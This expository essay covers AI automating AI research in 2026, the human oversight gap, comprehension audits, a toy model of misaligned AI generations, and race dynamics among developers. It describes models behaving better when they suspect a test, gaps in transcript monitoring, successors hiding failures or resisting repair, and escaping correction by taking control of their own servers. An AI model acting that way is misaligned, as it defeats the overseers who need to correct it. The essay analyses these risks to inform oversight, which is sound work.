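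OpenAI reports a similar trend. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures from a second OpenAI report in November. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

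These rates can rise even if the agents don't improve. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, and someone who has learned which jobs an agent usually fails at will stop assigning them. The averages also combine tasks with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

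METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from inside for 11 weeks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's estimate of the rate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the historical rate depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence to avoid helping other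 developers speed up.

AI is probably accelerating AI research, perhaps by a lot, but people are still involved. On Anthropic's scale for rating the automation of its research tasks, Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of the work fully autonomously.

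### What people still decide

OpenAI wrote in a September report that people still set its research priorities, choose which ideas and results deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. By November its position was that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI's usage data support this. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months before the report.

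OpenAI's staff were less sure that this would continue. The Rundown AI reports that staff interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgment, complained about "AI slop", and said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

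Anthropic tried to measure judgment directly, using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour that set the work back. It showed Claude models only what had happened before each detour and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude that knew how the session had turned out then compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's suggestion as better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

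Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher had gone astray, so they are a poor basis for comparing people with AI. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's moves are weak in a share w of cases and strong in the rest, and both results apply to the same model, the model has the better suggestion in

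0.64w + 0.20(1 − w)

of cases. This is more than half only if w is above about 68%. Anthropic's researchers presumably don't go wrong in two-thirds of their decisions, so they probably still had better judgment overall than the models of early 2026. The trend is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic put the same 129 moments to each model and the newer one did clearly better.

Anthropic answers the objection that the work left to people is also the work that matters most by arguing that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart. It says that in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that Claude is already good at this. It adds that "research taste", the judgment about which problems and results matter, may be one more ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires.

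This reply concerns the speed of progress and is less convincing about control. People who set an AI's goals and decide whether to release it could keep most of their authorship while doing very little of the work, much as a film director does without operating the camera or sewing the costumes. But directors watch the footage, and if people can't tell what the agents have made, their decisions about it give them little control.

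### More to check and fewer people who understand it

Chan and colleagues say that people oversee AI research to the extent that they understand it and use that understanding to control what it produces. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much people achieve, both of which automation can change.

Having AI write the code could make development easier for people to oversee. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it. AI agents leave extensive logs, and a company can watch them continuously, which human employees would not accept. AI can also help with the checking, and might eventually make fewer mistakes than people. Anthropic now has Claude review proposed changes to its code, and estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers missed and that led to past incidents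 on claude.ai.

But automation also produces much more to check. Suppose an engineer used to spend six hours a day writing code and two hours reviewing colleagues' code. If every engineer's output rises eightfold and careful reading takes as long per line as before, each engineer now has 16 hours of reviewing to do each day. Automation has freed the six hours of writing time, but an engineer who spent all eight hours reviewing could still read only half of the new code. The rest would go unread or be read by an AI. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

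The volume of work to check is also growing quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases the estimate in its title on what OpenAI's researchers would have paid for their agents at list prices. Part of the growth may come from a switch to more expensive models, so the volume of work may be growing more slowly.

Anthropic's figures suggest how little of this work people see. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's measurements, the company's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and human reviewers read the 50 or so with the highest priority, or about one in 2,000. This may be a sensible use of their time if the automatic ranking is good, but they would not see misconduct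 that the ranking misses or that occurs in the far larger number of transcripts that no system flags. Some models also already behave better when they suspect a test.

People may also lose the ability to judge what they do read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects warnings from employees of AI companies. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take true ownership of work done by models, and that he barely looks at raw code anymore. A pseudonymous colleague said they have no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first one produced. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

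These remarks are anecdotes, but Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomized experiments in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average they didn't save a significant amount of time. Experienced researchers should lose less because they already know their field, but the people who replace them will have learned it with AI from the beginning.

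Outside evaluators face a similar difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A threshold is of limited use if experts with unusual access can't agree whether a model has crossed it.

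### Making researchers explain the work

Chan and colleagues propose that companies track the oversight gap by measuring, for example, how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how many defects human reviewers miss. Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody has said which values of these measurements should make a company stop. In October 2026, they published a proposal to test people's understanding and halt the work if people fail the test.

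A comprehension audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. Independent auditors who work inside the company choose a piece of research, for instance a change to the way a model trains. They then ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. No single person has to know everything, but somebody on the team must understand each important part. The standard varies with the subject:

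- The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves, and how the work was done.
- It needs good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis behind them.
- It doesn't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, beyond what the industry generally knows.

If the team fails, it has to stop developing that piece of research, and any release that depends on it, until it can pass. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases.

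Auditors can't examine everything, so their chance of finding a failure depends on how common failures are. If a team doesn't understand 20% of its work, ten randomly chosen audits have an 89% chance of finding at least one example (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it doesn't understand 2%, the chance is 18%. Audits are therefore a good way to find a company that has generally stopped understanding its research, which is what Bodkin and colleagues mainly want them to do, but they are unlikely to find a single change that an AI has sabotaged.

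Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in leading open-source AI projects. They found that the amount of code had increased while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, with far lower rates for automated accounts. This fits their argument, but reviewers may also write fewer comments because the code is better or because a program has already pointed out the small mistakes.

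The audits would protect people's knowledge of what they are doing to the model, but they can't show that the model has good aims, because the standard doesn't require the team to explain the model's behaviour. If AI research eventually relies on mathematics that no person can follow, the team will fail every honest audit, and the company will have to stop or lower the standard.

### Passing aims down the generations

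Perhaps people wouldn't need to understand each new system if it reliably inherited good aims from the one before. An AI that shared its developers' aims would want its successor to share them too, and it might be better than any person at checking. Anthropic considers this possible, and suggests such systems could be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't make the next one safe. But it also warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

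A simple model shows how quickly small errors could compound. Imagine many separate lines of AI systems, each starting with a system that has the aims its developers intended. Every time a system builds its successor, there is a 5% chance that the successor loses those aims. If nobody repairs the failures, the share of lines that are still sound after 20 generations is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Each step succeeds 95% of the time, but a line has only a 36% chance of still being sound.

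Now let people find and repair some of the failures. If S is the share of sound lines, p the chance of losing the aims in each generation and r the chance that people repair a failed line, then

next S = (1 − p) × S + r × (1 − S)

In the long run, repairs and new failures balance, and the share of sound lines settles at r / (r + p), where r is the repair rate and p is the loss rate. With a 20% repair rate and a 5% loss rate, the share is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%, but other rates give quite different results.

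| Loss per generation | Repair per generation | Sound after 20 generations | Sound in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 36% | 0% |
| 5% | 1% | 41% | 17% |
| 5% | 5% | 56% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 1% | None | 82% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 83% | 50% |
| 1% | 20% | 95% | 95% |

Better methods of passing on aims help a lot at first. Without repair, cutting the loss rate from 5% to 1% raises the share after 20 generations from 36% to 82%. But at 1% the share falls to 37% after 100 generations, and if AI systems designed their successors in days, 100 generations could pass within a year or two. As long as some risk of loss remains, only repair keeps the share from eventually falling to zero.

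Repair is therefore the most important part of the human role, but there are reasons to expect it to weaken as systems improve. People have to notice a failure before they can repair it, and a more capable system can hide one better. People also have less time between generations and more work to read. If they rely on AI to check a system, the checker may come from the same line of models and share the system's faults. A system with the wrong aims might also resist repair, because repair would stop it from achieving them.

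If the repair rate starts at 20% and halves every five generations, while the loss rate stays at 5%, about 54% of lines are sound after 20 generations instead of 80%, and the share is still falling. The model also assumes that people always get another chance to repair a failed line. If a failed line instead has a 2% chance in each generation of escaping all further correction, for example by taking control of its own servers, about 6% of lines are beyond repair after 20 generations and about 30% after 100, even with a steady repair rate of 20%.

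These numbers are invented, and an optimist can reasonably choose others. As AI gets better at alignment research, the loss rate could fall faster than the repair rate. If both halved together, the long-run share would stay the same. In the model, every loss is also equally serious, but a successor might be a little too eager to finish its tasks and still hand over power when people ask for it. On the other hand, real lines are not independent, because a few companies build the leading systems with similar methods, so one mistake could affect all of them in the same generation.

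### Is losing the human role the plan?

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that the leading companies are deliberately removing people from AI development. Even after the incidents of 2026, she writes, they intend to have AI do most of the work of developing better AI rather than increase human oversight of the next models. People would read AI-written reports about experiments run by AI, and new reports would arrive before they had finished the last ones. They couldn't monitor so many agents themselves, so they would depend on AI to tell them what was happening in the data centres. Piper thinks the public would try to stop this if it understood the plan.

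By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that works "under human supervision". It says that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and that it would slow or stop development if it couldn't make a system safe enough. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for an industry-wide slowdown at the same time.

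Piper's title therefore goes further than the companies' statements, since none of them plans to give up the final say. Her argument about attention is much stronger because it doesn't depend on what anyone intends. A company can sincerely plan to supervise 100,000 automated researchers and still have too few people to do it. Its supervisors would then approve whatever the agents recommend. Their right to refuse is worth little if their only account of the work comes from agents they have no reason to trust.

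In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, propose that developers stop trying to remove people from AI research and train AI specifically to do research with them. People and AI would choose problems together, plan experiments, and look for flaws in each other's ideas. Developers could build tests of how well an AI collaborates and train it to score highly, as they did with programming.

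Weston and Foerster argue that having people and AI do the research together would be safer, because people could steer it at every step. They also think it would be faster, because people and AI are good at different things and AI isn't yet mature enough to improve itself alone. The evidence from 2026 partly supports them. Agents still needed help with many of their longer tasks, and most of the good ideas reportedly came from people. Anthropic also thinks its evidence points towards a future in which AI does most of the development while people keep setting directions and judging results. Weston and Foerster want something similar, but with people taking a larger part in the experiments.

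Whether joint research can compete with full automation depends on how much time people take and how much they add. Anthropic mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If people keep a share h of the original work, and AI does the rest s times as fast as people did, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

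If people keep 10% of the work and AI is three times as fast as they are, joint research runs 2.5 times as fast as before and full automation runs 3 times as fast, so keeping people slows research only a little. When AI is 20 times as fast as people, joint research runs 6.9 times as fast as before and full automation 20 times. When AI is 100 times as fast, the speedups are 9.2 and 100. However fast AI becomes, joint research can never run more than 10 times as fast as before.

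People might make up for slowing research down by steering it away from dead ends. If their judgment doubles the value of the results, joint research achieves more than AI working alone, but only until AI is about 11 times as fast as people. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that developers are still well below this point. Weston and Foerster could therefore be right about the present if human judgment adds that much, but they would be wrong about a future in which AI is much faster or has good research judgment of its own.

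They don't really deny this. They expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and they expect joint research, if it succeeds, to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Yet they also want people to remain a necessary part of all decision-making. That is hard to combine with such a superintelligence, which wouldn't need people for the research. People would keep their part only because they had decided to and had made sure the system would respect that decision.

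Developers could help joint research keep up with full automation for longer by reducing the human share of the work. If people did 1% of the work instead of 10%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 times to 100 times. But people would have a tenth of the time for checking, and the repair rate would probably fall too, so joint research would lose much of what made it safer. Developers who wanted people to keep a real part in the work would eventually have to accept slower progress, which would be much easier if their competitors accepted it too.

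## Does it lower the risk when cautious developers take part?

A developer that slows down so people can keep checking its work may fall behind competitors that don't. Some developers conclude that careful people should keep competing anyway, because somebody will build powerful AI with or without them. Humans build the AI in either case, so we can't use the builder's advantage to judge whether these developers are right.

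### The case for joining

Anthropic explains in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it exists largely because it believes safety research has to use the most capable models. Some dangers may appear only in systems with nearly human abilities, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method holds up as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who work with them can produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic adds that buying access to another company's model isn't enough, because researchers need their own model if they want to retrain it or study its internals.

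Anthropic also hopes to change how others behave. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He proposes a middle way, a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful development can succeed commercially and so makes others compete on safety. In a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes, Anthropic calls this "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

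The bet depends on several premises:

- Other developers will build powerful AI, about as soon, whether or not this one takes part.
- Safety research needs the most capable models, and the researchers' own organization has to build them.
- A leading developer can get its rivals and governments to act more carefully.
- The developer is more careful than its rivals and stays that way under commercial pressure.
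- Its entry doesn't speed up the race by enough to cancel the benefits.

### Would it happen anyway?

Several American and Chinese companies train advanced models, so powerful AI would probably arrive without any particular one of them. But each of five developers could be right that the other four would continue without it, and powerful AI still might not arrive if all five stopped. Even if it would arrive regardless, a company's entry could make it arrive sooner. If it arrives two years sooner, the world has two fewer years to do safety research beforehand.

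A public statement from October 2025 provides a little evidence about who might be willing to stop. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six signatories on Anthropic's staff, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, but none from the leadership of those companies. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, did sign. Signing is easy, and Zhang might not have stopped in practice, but his signature is slight evidence against the assumption that no Chinese developer would consider an agreement.

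### Does safety research need the frontier?

Later events have supported much of what Anthropic wrote about research in 2023. Studying how models behave when they suspect a test requires models capable enough to suspect one. However, the best investigation of why Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people came from a government institute that doesn't train frontier models. Its researchers needed access, which a developer can give to outsiders. But outsiders depend on the developer's permission, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show how much a company can hold back.

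The need for capable models also doesn't explain why a careful developer should be in first place. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, releasing Claude to the public only once the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. That policy gave researchers a capable model while adding less to the commercial race. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic was winning the race whose dangers Amodei described.

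*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply in which Amodei writes that the forces behind a race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company exerting them is at the frontier. This may be true, because rivals have more reason to copy a leader than a straggler. But the same argument would justify nearly anything that helps a company keep its lead, including the rushed development it entered the race to prevent.

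### How a race wears down caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

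A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The larger the maximum capability μ, the more skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is small, a team can overtake almost anyone by dropping its precautions.

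The teams then settle into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has now added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

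s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If μ/(en) is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

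| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more knowledge both make the race more dangerous in every column. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, since it will probably lose if it plays safe. When everyone's capability is public, the leader also takes risks if the second team is close behind. Both effects can reverse. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, an extra team can lower the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. When both enmity and μ are low, making everyone's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

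In the model, lower enmity always reduces the risk. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk with three fully informed teams drops from 53% to about 32%. To lower enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams or agreeing on common aims.

Some of the model's assumptions overstate the risk in real AI development. It assumes a single race with one winner, whereas several companies have led in turn and have had chances to correct their mistakes. It also assumes that safety research never spreads between teams and that precautions always slow a team down, although some also make a product more reliable and so easier to sell. But the model understates the risk by assuming that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real developers who underestimate the danger would take fewer precautions than the model predicts.

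The larger difficulty in using the model to judge Anthropic's bet is that it doesn't include a careful developer. All its teams are equally afraid of disaster and equally eager to win. But it is easy to add a team that always chooses complete safety. With μ = 1, maximum enmity, and no team knowing its own or any other team's capability, two ordinary teams create a 50% risk of disaster. If the careful team replaces one of them, the remaining ordinary team finds it worthwhile to take more precautions, and the risk falls to about 12%. If the careful team instead joins as a third competitor, it wins only about 4% of the time, the other two become very slightly less safe, and the risk stays at about 50%.

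With μ = 2, the careful team does better, winning about 23% of the time. But two ordinary teams would have been completely safe by themselves, and the careful team's arrival gives them a reason to cut corners, which raises the risk from zero to about 18%. In these examples, a careful developer helps if it replaces a racer, but is useless or harmful if it joins as an additional competitor. The calculation is unfair to Anthropic's argument in one respect, because the careful team can influence the outcome only by competing, not by inventing a safety method that the others adopt or persuading a government to regulate them.

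### When joining raises the total

A simpler sum leaves room for those benefits. Suppose that the other developers would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if left to themselves. A careful developer would carry only 10%, and it has a 30% chance of leading if it joins. The total risk is then

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%

Joining has lowered the risk by three percentage points. Now suppose that joining also speeds up the race and adds four points to the risk that every developer carries, including the careful one:

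0.7 × 24% + 0.3 × 14% = 21%

In this example, the careful developer is much safer than its rivals, but the world would be safer without it because its entry raised the total risk from 20% to 21%.

In general, joining lowers the total only if

q × (R − r) > a

where q is the developer's chance of leading, R is the risk its rivals carry, r is the risk it carries itself, and a is the number of points that its entry adds for everyone. A developer with a small chance of leading has to be far more careful than its rivals to make up for even a little extra haste. With the figures above, the benefit disappears once the entry adds more than three points.

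The benefit also depends on which developer the newcomer displaces. The 20% could be the average of two equally likely leaders, one with a 12% risk and one with 28%. In that case, before any effect on speed, joining would lower the risk by 0.6 points if the newcomer took its whole 30% chance of leading from the more careful rival, and by 5.4 points if it took that chance from the reckless one. A company that attracts safety-minded staff and customers may well compete mostly with the developer they would otherwise have chosen, which is probably not the most reckless one.

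Joining could still lower the overall risk if the newcomer makes its rivals safer. If its research and example lower each rival's risk by two percentage points, the total in the accelerated race is 0.7 × 22% + 0.3 × 14%, or 19.6%, which is slightly better than if it had stayed out. All these figures are invented, and small changes to them reverse the answer. To be sure whether a real developer raises or lowers the risk, one therefore needs good evidence about how it affects the speed of the race and other companies, as well as about its own precautions.

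Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since the risk depends on how developers build it. That is correct, and the sum allows for this because every number in it depends on people's choices. But the speed of the race also depends on people's choices, and a careful developer may increase it without intending to.

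### What happened in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities. In 2023, the company said it planned to commit to developing models beyond certain thresholds only if it could meet safety standards. In February 2026, it removed its unilateral commitments to pause. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin later described the change as abandoning a promise to slow or stop if the company couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

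A careful developer has a reasonable case for continuing when its competitors do. If it stops, the lead may pass to someone less careful, which is the outcome its participation was meant to prevent. But this reasoning also justifies continuing at the moment when the developer's carefulness is supposed to matter most. A policy that allows a pause only when competitors pause too offers little protection if they don't.

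Anthropic supported the option of a coordinated pause in June. That month, Amodei conceded that transparency laws, export controls on chips and similar measures were "not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible. By September he was arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Pachocki also called for slower scaling that month. People inside two leading companies were now describing the race as too fast, which gives some support to the worry about haste.

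OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning in August, and halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. It remained among the leading developers afterwards, so it seems a developer can pause for a week or two without losing its position, even in a close race. This is weak evidence about a six-month pause, which would give rivals time to release several new models.

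Some staff thought competition had already outweighed safety. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. Fortune (2026) reported his view that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports the company's response that it has some of the industry's strongest safeguards and has always been open about the risks. Anthropic also pointed to its scaling policy, which no longer included the unilateral pause commitments by then.

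Calvin criticized much more than that policy. He listed nine items, including $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and predated the call to slow down. He conceded that the company could have better handled the remark, a letter to Congress about its models' hacking incidents, and a draft bill.

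He also gave his own list, writing that in the past year Anthropic had accepted commercial costs to add strong safeguards against biological weapons, delay its Mythos model and refuse sales to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these measures were costly. Costly measures are better evidence of caution than statements, since a company that only wanted a good reputation would prefer something cheaper. But they don't show whether the company reduces the risk overall, because it could accept these costs and still speed up its rivals.

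Anthropic's effect on governments is similarly mixed. The company supported SB 53, a California law that, as Amodei explains, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with revenue below $500 million a year. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version than passed. But the company's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz found it not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) as saying that some ideas, including those on pacing, were so new that the company hadn't worked out whether they could become law.

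### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff, weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that benefit itself. The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center added in its announcement that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage.

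The next day's share offering raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, so he is a party to the dispute. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes the tension between the interests of new shareholders and the company's legal form as a public benefit corporation, which is meant to keep short-term profit from affecting its safety priorities. Unlike a research group, those shareholders could lose billions of dollars from a pause.

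More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They include Nate Soares, who fears that superintelligence will kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible and presumably doesn't object to Anthropic speeding it up. The signatories agree that Anthropic shouldn't gain power because of its reputation for safety, but they would disagree strongly about whether its disappearance would lower the risk. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence about Anthropic's net effect on the risk.

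The statement's main sentence also leaves that question open, because a company can be unsafe and still be safer than whoever would replace it. The careful developer in the calculation, for example, carried a 14% risk against its rivals' 24%. Amodei had addressed several of the same charges in his reply to Calvin a month earlier, admitting mistakes but defending Anthropic's record as a whole. Independent tests do not clearly settle the narrower question of whether Anthropic builds safer models than its rivals. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, one Anthropic model attacked more often than any other model, but the company's later models almost never attacked.

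In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than others. But he is sure that anyone who does so must do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By this standard, even the most careful developer must try to end the race, and those efforts matter more than its position in the race.

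### Joining, staying out or slowing down together

A developer that stays out of the AI race adds nothing to it but gives up most of its influence over how others develop AI. A company that has already joined faces a different choice. If its early products drew money and rivals into the field, closing now wouldn't undo that, and its staff and computing power might go to competitors. So someone could consistently think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that closing it in 2026 would also be a mistake.

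Coordinated restraint could achieve more than either. In the earlier example, an agreement to slow down might remove the four points of risk from extra haste and give every developer time to cut its original risk by a quarter. The total risk would then be about 13% (0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 7.5%) with the careful developer taking part, and 15% without it. In this example, the agreement lowers the risk much more than the careful developer's participation does, so the developer might contribute most by helping to bring the agreement about.

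The attempts in 2026 did not get far. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed at the White House on September 29. The accord is voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Better audits may make each company safer, but they wouldn't stop the companies from racing each other.

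Companies that agree to slow down also risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude. The industry asked for an exemption, which Hanley and Rao (2026) call "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They are right to be wary, since an agreement to release fewer products could suit the companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Karpf asks whether the industry should set its own pace at all. A government could set it instead, but an American limit would leave Chinese developers free to continue, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president turned down cooperation with China.

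Each side in an agreement would need to know roughly what the others were building. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous, because teams that see a close rival take more risks. They also note that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement requires. Developers who publish their progress without an agreement could therefore make the race more dangerous without getting the benefit of an agreement. It would be safer to give the information to an inspector who reports only whether each company is keeping to the agreed limit.

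### Measuring a developer's effect

Outsiders can estimate how much safer a developer is than its rivals by giving all their models the same tests, as long as the models can't tell they are being tested. The developer's effect on the speed of AI development is harder to observe. If rivals repeatedly moved releases forward or raised their spending in response to its products, that would count heavily against its participation. Internal planning documents would be better evidence of this than dates alone, since companies may be reacting to the same new chips or research.

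Measuring Anthropic's influence also requires estimating what its rivals would have done without it. A rival that adopts a safeguard soon after Anthropic does may be copying it, or may have been planning it already. Researchers could check whether the rival's staff cited Anthropic's work. They could also check whether companies copied Anthropic when it weakened its safety policies, such as by removing its pause commitments. If companies copied these changes more readily than the safeguards, Anthropic's influence would be making the race worse.

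A developer could make itself easier to judge by saying in advance what would change its mind. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if safety proved nearly impossible, it would sound the alarm and might support halting AI progress. It admitted that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot, and proposed to act as though the danger were real until there was enough evidence against it. Amodei's call for a slower pace is a step towards this, but outsiders can't tell how much worse the evidence would have to get before Anthropic itself stopped. If it named the specific test results that would make it stop, and an independent body ran the tests, investors and rivals would know when to expect a halt, and the public could see whether the company kept its word.

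## Can humans lose power even if developers build what they intended?

If an independent body ran such tests, every developer passed them, and every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, the builder's advantage would have worked about as well as it could. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could still lose control of its future, because companies, cultures and governments would no longer need people. Their argument, which first appeared in January 2025, doesn't depend on any AI seeking power or disobeying.

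### Why institutions serve people

People influence economies and governments deliberately when they vote or choose one product over another. They also do it without trying, because companies need staff, armies need soldiers and governments need taxpayers. A government that starves its farmers soon has no food, whether or not the farmers can vote. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this second kind of influence because no society has ever been without it. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

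1. Institutions serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
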